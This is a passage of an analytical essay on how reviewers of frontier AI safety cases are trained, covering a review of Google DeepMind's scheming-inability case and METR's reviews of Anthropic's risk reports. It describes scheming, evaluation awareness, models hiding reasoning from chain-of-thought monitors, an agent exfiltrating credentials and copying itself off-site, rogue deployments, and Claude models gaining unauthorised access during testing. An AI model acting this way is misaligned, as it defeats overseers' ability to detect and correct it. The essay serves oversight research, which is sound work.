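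There is some evidence that simply asking people to look for defeaters helps. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Twelve had used defeaters and generally found them valuable, though they weren't always sure when to stop looking. One recalled that their organisation found about 25 new problems the first time it tried the technique, although it had already written safety cases for earlier releases. This is one person's memory, and a second look of any kind might have found some of them. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers in the ideas behind Assurance 2.0, but give no results.

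### Three months of reviewing

Each member of the team gave about one day a week for three months, which added up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They began by studying Assurance 2.0 and its notation. A week later, each member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts and whether it seemed complete. A six-week structured review followed.

The reviewers first tried to establish what the safety case was for. Working separately, they came up with 14 possible purposes between them, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to make a decision about Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. They chose to judge it by the standards for a deployment decision, which makes some of their criticisms less surprising. For example, they found no structured list of hazards or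 target for acceptable risk, but a research paper might not need either.

The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the team had to define it too. It settled on more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

Two members of the review team checked the logic of separate branches of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team listed roughly 20 defeaters, or doubts about the argument, and Google DeepMind had already noted about half of them. The developer was therefore quite good at finding doubts about its own argument, but the reviewers complained that it had neither refuted them nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

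The team then worked out how a deployed model might cause severe harm. It divided the whole system into 11 components, including the software that gives the model its tools, the memory that carries information between sessions, and the people who approve its actions. Google DeepMind had mainly tested one of these, the language model. In one of the team's scenarios, a researcher mistakenly gives an AI agent powerful credentials and open internet access during a test. The agent copies passwords and sensitive code, and sets itself up on a computer outside the company. Stealth and situational awareness would help it but aren't necessary, because the researcher has already removed the obstacles.

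This was more work than a reviewer would normally do. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say that evaluators should understand the main reasons and examine selected areas closely, but not rebuild the case. The team rebuilt missing parts of the case because it had little contact with the developer. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, but there was no continuing exchange. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. They also found that doing their own analysis gave them a deeper understanding. Rebuilding parts of a case may therefore be good training for reviewers, even though it slows the review.

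### What the review found

One major finding was that the main claim went further than the argument. The safety case claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims conflicted with the developer's. Most of the paper is about scheming, which is only one way a misaligned model could cause harm. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. This made that assumption much more important.

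The team attacked that assumption in one of its three counter-cases. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers cited two disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders.

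CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the claim as Google DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Google DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But a hostile model might do on purpose what an employee did by mistake, and would then need only enough stealth to make a harmful change look routine.

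Finding this kind of counter-example probably doesn't take years of reviewing. CrowdStrike's failure was in the news, and a newcomer could think of it if someone asked whether an ordinary employee had ever caused that much damage. Writing a counter-case encourages a reviewer to ask such questions, but it doesn't replace knowledge, since someone who had never heard of either disaster would have had to search for one.

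The other two counter-cases were that the tests couldn't support the conclusion, and that testing a model isn't enough without evidence about the organisation running it. The first of these drew on another major finding, that there was less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon.

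### Weighing the evidence

The reviewers assessed each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. Good's measure of the weight of evidence *E* for a claim *C* is:

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

The reviewers criticized one of Google DeepMind's stealth tests because a model could fail it through poor planning, which makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks stealth. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 90% of the time and a stealthy model would fail it 30% of the time. A failure is three times as likely from the model without stealth, so it would raise a reviewer's belief that the model lacks stealth from 50% to 75%. If the test also required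 difficult planning, a stealthy model might fail it 80% of the time, and a failure would raise that belief from 50% to only 53%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. Their example is a wartime study of American military aircraft. Those that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended protecting the engines, even though they had fewer holes, because nobody had counted the holes in the aircraft that didn't return, and hits to the engine had probably brought many of them down. Similarly, test results measure only whether a model failed those tests, and concluding that it can't scheme in a real deployment requires further argument.

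The review team found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The team reached similar conclusions about situational awareness.

The reviewers found that formal weighing helped them think, but its output was not directly useful. They reported their judgments in words rather than numbers, partly because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Nine tests with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, if they were independent, but perhaps little more than 3 if they all measured the same thing. A precise calculation is therefore not much use until someone has judged how far the tests overlap.

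The review's lead author, Stephen Barrett, had run into a similar problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but the team would have needed 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the result (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They found numbers hard to justify, but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety case. Most practitioners seem to share these doubts, as 13 of the 19 whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had a negative opinion of numerical methods. A course could therefore teach reviewers to ask whether a dangerous model would have produced the same test results, without spending much time on the calculations.

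### What the first reading caught

At the end of the project, the team went back to the doubts its members had written down at the first reading. Together, these included many of the concerns the team later developed in the structured review. Members had also seen at once that the safety case was incomplete. Because they had studied the method only the week before, these results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to train reviewers quickly.

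However, the review doesn't show that studying Assurance 2.0 led the team to raise these doubts. People with their backgrounds might have raised them anyway, and the team had no control group that read the safety case without studying the method.

That list was also the work of the whole team. Suppose each of six people independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing a particular flaw, roughly how often the BMJ's reviewers caught a major error. At least one of them will notice it 91% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁶). The real figure would be lower, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Even so, several newcomers reading separately could do much better than one, without any of them becoming an expert.

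*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a clear correlation between the number of concerns a member saw at the first reading and their experience in AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance. This is some evidence for the value of experience, but it can't be strong with only six people. Two unrelated rankings of six people have a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in eight. The finding also doesn't show whether knowledge of AI evaluations or practice in judging arguments mattered more, or whether members who noted more concerns were right more often.

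The team also found a few significant points in its early notes that it had not developed. The safety case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. It treated that capability as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. A model wouldn't need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. The paper described its argument as an inability argument but also relied on human oversight, which is normally part of an argument that a developer can control a capable model.

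These points are important, and the reviewers thought they might have developed them with more time. Dividing the work could also have left them undeveloped, because a doubt that doesn't fit anyone's assigned task is easy to drop. Checking the final report against the first notes takes very little time, and an instructor could teach that habit in minutes.

The quality of the team's findings is harder to assess, because no independent judge scored them and the team had no sound safety case to review for comparison. The defeaters that Google DeepMind had also listed are more convincing, since both sides recognised them.

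The newcomers also had expert help. The review credits Barrett and Bloomfield with the methodology and four other people with the investigation. Barrett had already led a study using Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield had helped invent it. The project was therefore partly an apprenticeship, and it can't show what the same newcomers would have achieved with only the written method.

### Training for the next team

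The reviewers also recommend a way to prepare new teams that know the technology but have no experience of reviewing safety cases:

1. The team leader, who should be the most experienced member, collects material on safety case standards and any relevant regulations. Members study it separately, then meet to agree on what it means.
2. An outside expert on the method can hold a workshop, answer questions and present reviews of other safety cases.
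3. The team can practise on a small safety case that another team has already worked through, and compare its methods and results with theirs.

In describing its own first reading, the team mentions only that members had studied the method the week before. The reviewers recommend the workshop and practice case to future teams but report no test of whether either works.

Reading is probably the easiest part to arrange, but like the half-day medical workshop, it may improve knowledge without improving judgment. Adelard, a consultancy Bloomfield has long worked with, sells a two-and-a-half-hour *introduction to structured assurance cases* that covers the main notations. An expert's examples may help more, especially if the expert explains what first made a reviewer suspicious.

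The practice case is the most promising part because it gives trainees quick feedback. But the earlier team, like a ShadowBox panel, may have been wrong, so the instructor should compare the two teams' reasons rather than count how often they agree. The instructor should also add some flaws to the practice case. The earlier team's work would still show trainees how much detail to go into and how to explain a doubt to a developer.

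New reviewers would need this training before they received a real safety case. The review took three months and appeared about 11 months after Google DeepMind published the safety case, which was meant to cover models from the following four months. A team that began training only after receiving the case would have even less chance of influencing the decision. Organisations that review repeatedly, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports, can train people between reviews.

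## METR's successive reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. No other outside organisation seems to have reviewed so many safety arguments from one frontier AI developer, so these reviews are the best place to look for signs that practice improves judgment in this field.

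A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its model poses. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first one as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It treats regular outside review as a goal. METR therefore sees new reports from Anthropic often enough to reuse what it learned from the last one.

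### The assumptions checklist

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. Its three general claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

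METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The reviewers rated 16 claims on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether they agreed. They called an issue "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim but not on the main conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect that conclusion. They found no critical issues.

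Much of the argument depended on facts that only Anthropic's staff could know, so METR sent the company a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. For example, the reviewers wanted to assume that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce one of the dangerous abilities under review.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour.
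- The model had never, at any point in training, tried to make test results misleading.
- Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential.

The assumption about penalties matters because monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model that loses reward whenever it writes about cheating may learn to stop writing about it rather than to stop cheating. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

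This is the best example in any of the reviews of questioning that changed a safety argument. The reviewers only needed to see that the argument depended on the assumption and ask how Anthropic knew it was true. They didn't need to know the answer or sense that something was wrong. A newcomer could now send the same checklist, though writing it took people who understood how training works. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, so it had already written down some of what it learned from one developer when it began work with another.

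### Interviews with staff

METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

One interview is a very weak check. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows about a discrepancy and would mention it, interviewing one at random has a 10% chance of revealing it, while interviewing 15 has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15). Volunteers aren't a random sample, though, and people with something awkward to report may be more or less likely to come forward.

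An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. One of the remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without having to reason about it in writing, especially after the training pressure Anthropic found. The reviewers still thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

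### Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. The reviewers asked about more than two dozen points, but they do not mention a checklist or staff interviews in their account of the process.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major disagreements. First, Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to look for harmful goals, and a model that recognised it was being tested (evaluation awareness) could behave well until the test was over. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

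The review contains one clear case of reviewers using what they had learned the year before. The pilot report had listed conditions that had to stay true for its conclusion to cover later models. One was that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The new report left this condition out, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Having read the earlier report helped, but a newcomer comparing the two reports could have found the same omission in an afternoon.

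Another judgment would be harder to put in a checklist. Anthropic had published worrying results from a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. The disclosure made the reviewers slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

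After Anthropic revised its report, METR reviewed it again and, unlike the year before, published both reviews. METR recommends the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for the 3 March version, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The overall verdict stayed the same.

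The public was already using Opus 4.6 at the time, so the shorter list of issues reflects a better argument rather than a safer model. Similarly, HSE's notes to oil operators mostly improved their paperwork.

### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

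METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had now seen the survey questions, and several problems came from the wording:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon be able to replace a junior colleague, and the result would have looked the same.
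- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five employees gave answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up with them. It didn't do the same with the rest, so someone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" had no similar chance to correct the mistake.

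One of those five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

The reasoning also had a gap. Even if the survey had shown that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, the model might still have sped that research up dangerously. Humans could keep choosing the research direction while AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

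METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. The reviewers said that without outside evidence they would probably have disagreed.

METR's reviewers rated none of the issues critical, because on METR's scale an issue is critical only if it makes the reviewers disagree with the conclusion. A report can therefore make a bad argument without receiving a critical issue if the reviewers believe its conclusion on other grounds. This makes sense if the public mainly wants to know how dangerous the model is. It would be a poor way to decide whether to release a new model, because reviewers would not have months of public use as evidence.

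### Four companies at once

Early in 2026 METR also tried writing a risk assessment itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

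It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

A reviewer should learn things from seeing four companies in one month that they can't learn from five reports by one company. Someone who knows only Anthropic's monitoring can't tell whether a weakness in it is unusual. METR's staff could compare the companies privately, though they tried not to invite such comparisons in the published version.

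The companies could not veto the publication, but any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. These may have been reasonable editorial choices, but a trainee who learned from them might have trouble telling which omissions were made for fairness and which for tact. QinetiQ's compliance in the Nimrod case was far worse, but QinetiQ was also an adviser with a relationship to protect.

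### The autumn 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. The 186-page report rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of it and had very different levels of access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions to it, though it could have vetoed the review, as it could the March and May reviews.

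METR examined the section on automated research much more closely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. This was part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

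METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had worded its findings. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published sentence was accurate, so a reviewer who had seen only the public version would have had little reason to object to it.

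Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. New reviewers could learn a lot from seeing how METR chose between them, but few people outside METR will be able to.

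### Why the verdict changed

The table compares the three reviews for which METR published the most detail. In all three, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research |
| Time from start to publication | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Issues in the earlier version | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
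| Issues in the later version | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| Was Anthropic's evidence enough? | Yes | Doubtful in places, and weeks of public use added confidence | No |

The ratings and severity levels stayed much the same, which makes the reviews easier to compare. METR kept asking for unpublished details, and from March it published reviews of both the original and the revised argument. It used interviews once in 2025 and then on a much larger scale in autumn 2026.

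METR's verdict was harsher in May partly because its reviewing had improved. In March, its specific objection to the staff survey was minor. It said that Anthropic had overstated the result and that the company's follow-up might have pressured the five employees. The reviewers said they couldn't judge how serious this was without knowing more about the follow-up. By May they had summaries of the follow-up conversations and the survey questions, and had found two significant problems with the survey as evidence. They had learned what to ask for, and also had more time and a narrower subject.

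The May report was also weaker, because its conclusion depended mostly on the survey. The March report's argument also covered the model's goals, its ability to hide them and the safeguards around it, and these could still support the conclusion if the survey failed.

But the most important factor is probably that the question had become harder, which is why Anthropic relied on the survey. In 2025 the company could point out that Opus 4 often made obvious mistakes on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. Opus 4.6 did too well on the available tests for them to rule much out. METR had anticipated this, and had advised Anthropic in 2025 to develop ways of setting an upper limit on the abilities of models that could work for tens or hundreds of hours. Unlike in offshore oil, a test that settles a question in frontier AI may no longer do so a year later.

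To separate these explanations, METR could give the 2025 pilot report to reviewers who had worked only on later reports, without showing them the original review. If they found many more real problems in it than the first reviewers did, that would show that METR's reviewing had improved, but not which people had improved, since different staff may have worked on each review.

Reviewers raised evaluation awareness in both 2025 and March 2026. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed it among the report's own limitations, under a heading that says it may be more common than the company believes. In November a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), complained that Anthropic still offered little or no estimate of how it changed the behaviour of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's recognition of the problem supports the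 objection in a way that repetition by reviewers alone would not. New reviewers can add evaluation awareness to their list of questions.

### Judgments without a score

No outcome has yet shown whether METR's judgments of overall risk were right. The absence of a catastrophe, like an accident-free career, is weak evidence of good judgment. If each of five models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 95% chance that none of them did (0.99^5).

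Smaller incidents could provide more feedback if people noticed them. In March 2026 the reviewers said they were more confident about Opus 4.6 because it had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

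One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The incident happened in testing rather than public use and was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute METR's verdict. But if an incident like this can go unnoticed for seven months, a few weeks without a known incident is weak evidence of safety. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that claims of finding none would be more convincing.

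Reviewers can find out much sooner whether they were right about a particular safeguard. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 review, METR published a project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The reviewers could have written down beforehand how likely they thought each system was to fail, then checked their estimates against the results. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models in advance, but METR's own verdicts use phrases such as "very low", which can't be scored against results.

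## Teachers and practice material for frontier AI reviewers

Frontier AI has some experienced reviewers. By December 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and assessed four companies in its own pilot. Another team had completed one review, of Google DeepMind's safety case, and OpenAI had named four outside organisations to examine its models. Together these groups probably include dozens of capable reviewers, but not hundreds.

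Frontier AI reviewers have narrow experience. Someone who worked on all five METR reviews would have seen one developer's arguments over 13 months, while Britain's offshore inspectors received 216 cases by a single deadline. Nobody has yet found out whether a verdict on a frontier model's overall risk was right, so trainees have no way to identify a reviewer whose judgments have mostly been correct. They could still learn procedures and good questions from these reviewers.

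The field may not need many reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. The Google DeepMind review took about four months of one person's full-time work. At that rate, reviewing each of the 12 companies once a year would occupy about four people full-time, and reviewing each every three months would occupy about 16.

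These estimates are low because some proposals call for much more than reviewing one document. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine a company's computing hardware, information security and decision-making as well as its models. (Several of them work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.) But even ten times the higher estimate is only 160 people, few enough for instructors to correct each trainee's work individually.

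### What the new rules require

California passed two laws on outside review on 9 September 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028, and it must consider whether each applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". The agency will have to decide what counts as sufficient. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a reviewer. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

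The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, is more specific about competence. It would require large frontier developers to commission an outside report every year. From 2029, they could use only accredited reviewers, who would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models.

The New York reviewers would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. What they call an adequacy review examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Judging a safety case is much closer to an adequacy review, since a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly. The bill would also have reviewers compare the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with their own findings, which would take more judgment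 than checking compliance.

Six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements. But *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) also reports a gap, the lack of any standard for a rigorous audit.

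More rules may follow. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of independent verification organisations, including whether licensing them would be feasible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, has a subtitle on independent verification.

Requiring a review doesn't guarantee a useful one. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Neither SB 813 nor the New York bill makes applicants show that they can find known flaws in a safety case, but the agencies could add such a test when they write the detailed rules.

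### Who could teach which part

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of organisation that might conduct compliance reviews. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) low on AI expertise and high on experience of compliance reviews. AI evaluation organisations such as METR got the opposite ratings. The table adds two groups they did not rate, and its last column is inferred from the cases in earlier sections.

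| Possible teacher | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | What it could probably teach best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | Tracing claims back to original records |
| AI evaluation organisations | High | Low | What a test of a model does and doesn't show |
| Safety engineers | Not rated | Not rated | Taking an argument apart and looking for defeaters |
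| Government institutes | Not rated | Not rated | Testing models and safeguards from several developers |

The ratings are the researchers' opinions and predate METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. The researchers also rated risk management, reputation and the ability to handle sensitive information, but not the ability to judge whether a safety argument holds. A high total would therefore be a poor reason to choose a teacher.

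Each group is skilled at some parts of safety review but not others. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An accountant who didn't know how language models work could have found the same mistake by comparing the total with the original answers. But that accountant might not see that a model can speed up AI research dangerously even if it can't replace a junior researcher.

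AI evaluators know more about the ways a test can mislead. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. They tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, although the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A course on interpreting tests would therefore need teachers who still test current models.

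Safety engineers have critiqued many more safety arguments than anyone in frontier AI. They could demonstrate how to restate a vague claim or write a counter-case, and run the workshop that the Google DeepMind reviewers recommend for new teams. They would need help deciding which doubts about an AI system are plausible. Long experience doesn't prove that a particular engineer can find flaws, so an organiser should test the teachers too.

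Government institutes may be able to compare several developers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the UK's AI Security Institute to help private firms become trusted reviewers. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, and other institutes and evaluators already use its testing software, Inspect. But the government would have to widen the institute's remit, and the institute can't compel companies to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Because access to new models can be interrupted, a course would be more dependable if it used older cases.

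Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialties. This suits fractionated expertise better than one general licence would, because someone could qualify to judge tests of a model without qualifying to judge a company's security. A lead reviewer would still have to decide what the specialists' findings mean for the overall risk, and none of the four groups gets enough feedback to show that it can teach that judgement.

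The number of specialties a team needs is uncertain. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team. But auditors benefit from large audits, and six people found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument without matching its staff role for role. A small team could bring in specialists when it reaches a question it can't answer, as the ISA Working Group expects assessors to do.

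### Finding cues without a master

A master gives an apprentice cues, correction and a sense of what the community accepts. Cues are the easiest of these to get without a master, because many people each know some of them. An instructor could interview METR's reviewers about the doubts that led Anthropic to revise its reports, and safety engineers about hazards they suspected before a test confirmed them. Each expert would contribute a few hours and then return to their own job.

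Cues borrowed from other fields can mislead, as the signs of infection in adults could mislead a nurse caring for newborns. A safety engineer might be reassured when a system has passed the same test for years, but an AI model may pass because it recognises the test. An instructor should therefore check each cue against confirmed flaws in frontier AI cases. Few flaws have been confirmed so far, so the list of reliable cues would be short at first.

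Reviewers with complementary skills could also teach each other, each explaining the parts of a safety case they know best. An AI evaluator and a safety engineer could read the same case together, stopping whenever one becomes suspicious so that the other can ask why. Together they might notice that a case both leaves out a hazard and relies on a test that couldn't have detected it.

### Criticism between equals

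Colleagues can also correct some of each other's mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied disagreements among AI safety researchers while building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Research proposals differ from safety cases, but judging either requires weighing an argument without knowing the right answer.

They made the test as follows:

1. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
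2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three and said how confident they were.
3. Those four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each person could revise their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label.

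After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 comparisons remained. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on scores from the pair that had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements and didn't know about relevant earlier work in another 9%. A peer can correct these mistakes without an expert's help. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Two peers can identify this kind of disagreement but may have no way to settle it.

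The benefit of discussion is less clear than the main result suggests. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, but the first figure covers all judgments and the second covers only those made with strong confidence. Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, chance could explain the difference.

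Even the 77% doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals were better. A model that matched every label would only have predicted these researchers' preferences. The figure also comes from comparisons that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought this was too little for a considered opinion.

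### Precedents and shared mistakes

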